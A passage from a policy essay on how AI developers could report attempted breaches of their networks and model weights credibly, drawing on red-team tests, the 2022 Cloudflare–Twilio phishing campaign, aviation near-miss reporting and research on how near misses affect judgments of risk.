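| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Program rules and the researchers' restraint | The break-in and one failed attempt before it | Wall Street Journal, almost eight weeks after the fix |
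| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | Not public | Not public | Anthropic's risk report, with details withheld |
| RAND-scale ratings, December 2026 | No internal access, according to Anthropic | Not public | Anonymous sources |
| UK institute's simulated network, December 2026 | The institute | All completed runs | The institute published it |

The first and last tests have complete or nearly complete records, but neither involved an AI developer's network. The three tests that did concern developers have incomplete records or none. Nobody has yet published how many times a skilled team tried to reach a developer's weights and how often it succeeded, which would be the most useful result here.

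The agreed limits of a test tend to exclude the systems that matter most. A company has good reason to forbid testers to touch its weights, since a mistake could damage or leak them, and careful researchers stop early anyway, as Hacktron did. If nobody reaches the weights in such a test, the agreement may be the reason, so the developer can't count the result as a success for its controls on the weights. Nor can it count a phishing email that never got past the mail server.

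Leaks have a different bias, because people alarmed by a result have more reason to contact a newspaper than people reassured by it. Two people chose to describe the ratings to the Financial Times, but if RAND had found one developer well above SL3, that might have stayed private. The reported ratings cover two companies, and neither the assessments nor their reasoning is public, so outsiders can't see which controls lowered the ratings.

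A developer could close much of this gap by giving outsiders access and letting them publish. Anthropic has begun doing this for another purpose. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess. It argues that it can't release all the evidence because some would help malicious actors or competitors, but that a trusted outsider can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

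The argument applies at least as well to network security, where the details are more dangerous to publish and the developer's claims are harder to check. The October arrangement covers Anthropic's models and safety practices, but the announcement includes no promise of a published test of the defenses around the weights. An evaluator with the same access to incident records and test results could publish how many attacks were attempted, how skilled the attackers were and what share succeeded, without revealing how any attack worked.

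## Blocked attacks and near misses reported in other industries

The best public evidence that one control stops real attackers comes from outside the AI industry. In July 2022, the same group tried to steal employees' passwords at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Twilio, which sends text messages and places calls for other businesses. The attackers got into Twilio but not Cloudflare.

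### Two companies and one phishing campaign

Cloudflare (2022) reported that on 20 July at least 76 of its employees received text messages in less than a minute, as did some of their relatives. The messages linked to cloudflare-okta.com, a copy of the page where staff log in through Okta, which manages logins for other companies. The attackers had registered the address less than 40 minutes earlier.

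Three employees, about 4% of the known recipients, entered their passwords. The fake page immediately sent each password to the attackers through the messaging service Telegram. It also asked for a one-time code, but Cloudflare's staff used hardware security keys instead. These keys don't work on a fake site, so the attackers couldn't log in even with the correct passwords.

Twilio's current and former employees received hundreds of similar texts in mid-July. Some entered their passwords, and the attackers used them to open internal administrative tools and read customer data, according to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022).

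| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | At least 76 employees, in one burst | Hundreds, to current and former employees |
| Employees who entered passwords | Three | "Some" |
| Second login step | Hardware key | Not stated; all staff got hardware keys afterwards |
| When the company noticed | Within about a minute | 4 August, more than two weeks after the texts |
| What the attackers obtained | Passwords they couldn't use | Access to data of 209 customers and to 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's login-code app |
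| First public account | 9 August | 7 August |

This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances vary one factor while leaving others much the same. The same attackers used the same method against both companies in the same month. Employees at both gave away passwords, but Cloudflare escaped. The most obvious remaining difference is Cloudflare's hardware keys.

Cloudflare's login records are stronger evidence than the comparison with Twilio because they show someone entering correct passwords and failing at the next step. Outsiders can be much less confident about which control stopped the SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI.

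Other differences may still have contributed to the outcome. Cloudflare's employees began reporting the texts within about a minute, the company warned all staff eight minutes later, and the hosting provider took down the fake page after 36 minutes. At a company that reacted more slowly, more people would probably have entered their passwords. Twilio may also have faced more attempts. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, which uses its own name for the group, reports that the attackers often targeted the same organization with several phishing sites within hours. Twilio had also already been breached on 29 June, probably by the same people, after an employee gave away login details over the phone, so the attackers may have started the July campaign knowing more about Twilio than about Cloudflare.

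The choice of companies is also a problem. Cloudflare published its account 20 days after the attack and two days after Twilio admitted its breach, when the comparison made Cloudflare look good. It also sells some of the security products it credited, and it turned the story into a marketing brochure, *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022). A company that had no hardware keys and escaped by luck would have had less reason to publish. A better study would list every company the group attacked, with its login method and the result.

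Cloudflare's account is unusually useful because it describes controls that failed. The company's monitoring for misuse of its brand missed the fake domain, which was too new to appear in the published list of registrations. Its web filter identified the domain only after some employees had clicked the link. Cloudflare also admitted that it already offered customers a control on newly registered domains but hadn't been using it itself. It claimed that its laptop security would have stopped the remote access software that the fake page offered next, but this was untested because no employee got that far.

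Twilio's updates show that early figures can be too low. The company counted about 125 affected customers on 10 August, 163 on 24 August and 209 in its final update on 27 October. It did not publicly report the June breach until that final update, although it had told the affected customers on 2 July. OpenAI and Mistral published their notices about poisoned software packages within days, so the damage those notices describe is best treated as a minimum.

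Cloudflare stopped these texts but was still vulnerable to other methods. In November 2023, intruders reached its internal wiki and source code using credentials that had been stolen in a breach of Okta and that Cloudflare had failed to replace. The hardware keys didn't prevent this because the stolen credentials worked without them. Cloudflare suspected that a state was behind the intrusion.

### How pilots report close calls

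Aviation has a system for collecting reports that companies would have little reason to publish. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed it. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

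The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and can't punish them. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the reporter and add many of the reports to a public database.

Pilots also have an incentive to report their own mistakes. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

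Because pilots report close calls voluntarily, the number of reports doesn't show how often close calls happen. An increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. The reports are useful for discovering what can go wrong, such as a pilot misreading a confusing chart, but an outsider judging an AI developer also wants to know how often the developer's defenses fail.

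### Attempts to copy the system for cybersecurity

In *That Was Close!*, Bair, Bellovin and colleagues (2018) proposed a voluntary Cyber Safety Reporting System based on the aviation model. Companies would report attacks and near misses to a neutral party, possibly in return for a reward, and researchers could study the combined data. A 2017 draft of the paper compares this system with mandatory reporting, which would produce better data and make companies bear more of the social cost of poor security, but would be hard to introduce and might cost more than it was worth. Bellovin and his co-author Shostack told an American government agency that rewards for reporting could transform what people know about which defenses work.

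A near miss in this sense includes an event that a control contained. Bair and colleagues would count, for example, an employee clicking a phishing link to a fake site that is already offline. Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) developed the proposal in *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, after a workshop on investigating cyberattacks. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) reports that Knake and colleagues argue near misses are easier to study than breaches, because a victim whose control worked has less to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity. Because near misses are also safer to disclose, they are poor evidence of a company's defenses when it publishes nothing else.

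The SolarWinds espionage campaign shows why companies need to investigate the attacks they block. In autumn 2020, security software at Palo Alto Networks stopped an intruder on a server that ran SolarWinds network management software. Staff traced the attempt to that server but did not find out how the intruder had got in. Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in SolarWinds' updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. Another security company, FireEye, uncovered the campaign that December after the spies broke into its network. Palo Alto Networks could truthfully have announced in the autumn that it had blocked an attack, but neither the company nor its readers would have known how serious the attack was.

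Governments have since adopted parts of the aviation model. In 2022 the United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake and colleagues) had urged such a board to report when security products failed to detect what they should have, because companies rarely investigate or report these failures. The board published several investigations, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

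The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on cybersecurity in important sectors, comes closer to near-miss reporting. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't, either because somebody prevented it or it never materialized. Organizations may report near misses voluntarily to national authorities, even if the directive doesn't otherwise cover them, and doing so must not create new obligations for them. This gives AI developers in Europe a confidential way to report blocked attacks. But van Steen and colleagues find that organizations still mostly react to incidents. They add that researchers lack a shared definition of a cyber near miss, and that existing datasets cover mainly successful attacks and malware.

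The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats. This could keep one developer from repeating another's mistake, as TWA repeated United's, but it doesn't help outsiders judge any member. A technology policy researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) suggested that people working on AI learn from the aviation system.

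AI developers would find it difficult to copy the anonymity of NASA's reports on aviation close calls. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so NASA can describe a close call without revealing which crew was involved. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so people who read that an intruder had nearly reached a leading model's weights would immediately start guessing which company it was.

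The aviation system also accepts reports from individuals, while the cybersecurity proposals mostly concern organizations. If an engineer at an AI developer sees a near miss that management would rather ignore, they can raise it internally or talk to a journalist, as happened after the breach of OpenAI's discussion forum. A confidential channel with legal protection would be another option.

### Why near misses can make people feel safer

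Dillon and Tinsley, whose experiment with NASA staff showed that people judge a narrow escape much like a success, also tested how near misses affect people's decisions. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm. Driving on through the storm carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

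Both groups knew the risk of wheel failure was 40%. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley explain the difference by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. The near misses made the storm feel less dangerous without necessarily changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found a similar effect with a hurricane threat. People who had heard about an earlier hurricane that did no harm were less likely to take protective measures than people who had heard nothing. The effect disappeared when the description of the earlier hurricane included obvious bad consequences. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near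 miss as a disaster that did not occur.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read about fictional colleagues who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots judged the flights that ended in a close call much like the ones that ended safely.

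Near misses may have a different effect in cybersecurity in some situations. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) found in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* that people with a previous near miss chose safer responses more often when the experiment described the options in terms of gains. Investors seem to like near misses. Schuetz and colleagues (2025) studied American companies that disclosed ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Share prices fell by 4.4% on average when the attack disrupted operations, but rose by 2.9% when the company narrowly avoided disruption.

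None of these studies tested how people read an AI developer's announcement, but the results suggest that its wording matters. "We stopped it" describes a disaster that didn't happen, while "Three of our employees gave away their passwords" draws attention to how far the attack got, much as visible damage did in the hurricane experiment. A developer that wants to reassure people therefore has a reason to leave out the details that would help them judge the risk.

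A block by a well-designed control is somewhat reassuring because it isn't luck. Van Steen and colleagues separate near misses in which a person or system acted to prevent harm from those in which inaction prevented it. In 2016, thieves tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. A Deutsche Bank employee questioned a payment instruction that misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", which prevented further losses of about $850 million or more. A company also avoids a loss when an employee believes a phishing email but is too busy to answer it, though it can't rely on that. The malicious Mistral packages that failed because of the attackers' own error were also lucky cases. Developers should say whether a defense stopped an attack or it failed by luck.

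### What an informative report would contain

A report needs seven pieces of information to be good evidence about the developer's defenses. The Cloudflare and Twilio accounts contain several of them, and most would be of little use to an attacker.

| Information | What the 2022 accounts contain | What attackers could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, with related ones grouped together | Cloudflare counted the texts in one campaign but gave no yearly total | Little from a total of blocked attempts |
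| Stage reached | At Cloudflare, correct passwords followed by a refused login | Little, since they saw the login fail |
| Who noticed | Employees reported the texts at both companies | Whether to expect alert staff |
| Time to detection | About a minute at Cloudflare; Twilio gives the date it noticed but not when the intrusion began | How long an intruder can stay hidden |
| What failed | Cloudflare's domain monitoring and web filter were too slow | A possible way in, until the company fixes it |
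| Outside confirmation | Twilio investigated with a forensics firm; Okta saw the same campaign | Very little |
| A rule, fixed in advance, for what to publish | Neither account mentions one | Very little |

The publication rule matters most because without it a developer can nearly always find a blocked attack to announce. A workable rule might commit the company to publishing every January how many targeted campaigns it detected, how far each one got and how long the company took to notice it, including for intrusions that succeeded. An auditor with access to the incident records would check the figures.

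The rule also has to define what counts as an attempt. Mail filters discard huge numbers of ordinary scam emails, and a developer that counted each one could report a blocking rate of almost 100% even if every serious attack succeeded. Van Steen and colleagues note that the boundaries between a normal event, an anomaly, a thwarted attack and an incident are often unclear. One solution is to count only campaigns aimed at particular employees or systems, plus any attack that runs code or obtains a password. The developer should choose its definition before knowing the year's results.

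Publishing details of a defense helps attackers more with some defenses than with others. Hardware keys work just as well when everyone knows that a company uses them, but a filter rule that recognizes one type of attachment loses much of its value once attackers know about it. Cloudflare published the attackers' phone numbers, network addresses and a fingerprint of their software. This gave other companies something to search for and probably did little to weaken Cloudflare's own defenses, because the attackers already switched resources easily. Twilio reported that they kept moving to new phone carriers and hosting providers after companies cut them off.

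Publication is riskier when a state spy may still be inside the network, because even a yearly total can give the spy a clue. Developers could withhold details of such cases until they have removed the intruder and fixed the weakness. In the most sensitive cases, they might have to delay publishing the count too.

In a confidential report to a regulator, a developer could explain exactly what failed. The regulator could compare developers, warn the others and notice when several had been attacked through the same supplier. But the regulator would then hold a detailed description of the weaknesses of every leading AI company, which would be worth stealing. It could reduce that risk by keeping technical details only briefly, or by inspecting them at the developer's offices.

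If companies report attacks confidentially, the public has to rely on the regulator's judgment. Publishing only industry-wide totals would protect individual companies, but investors and lawmakers would learn little about whether a particular developer could resist an attack by a state. To show that, the regulator would have to name each developer and publish at least a few verified facts about it, such as the number of serious attempts and the furthest stage any of them reached.
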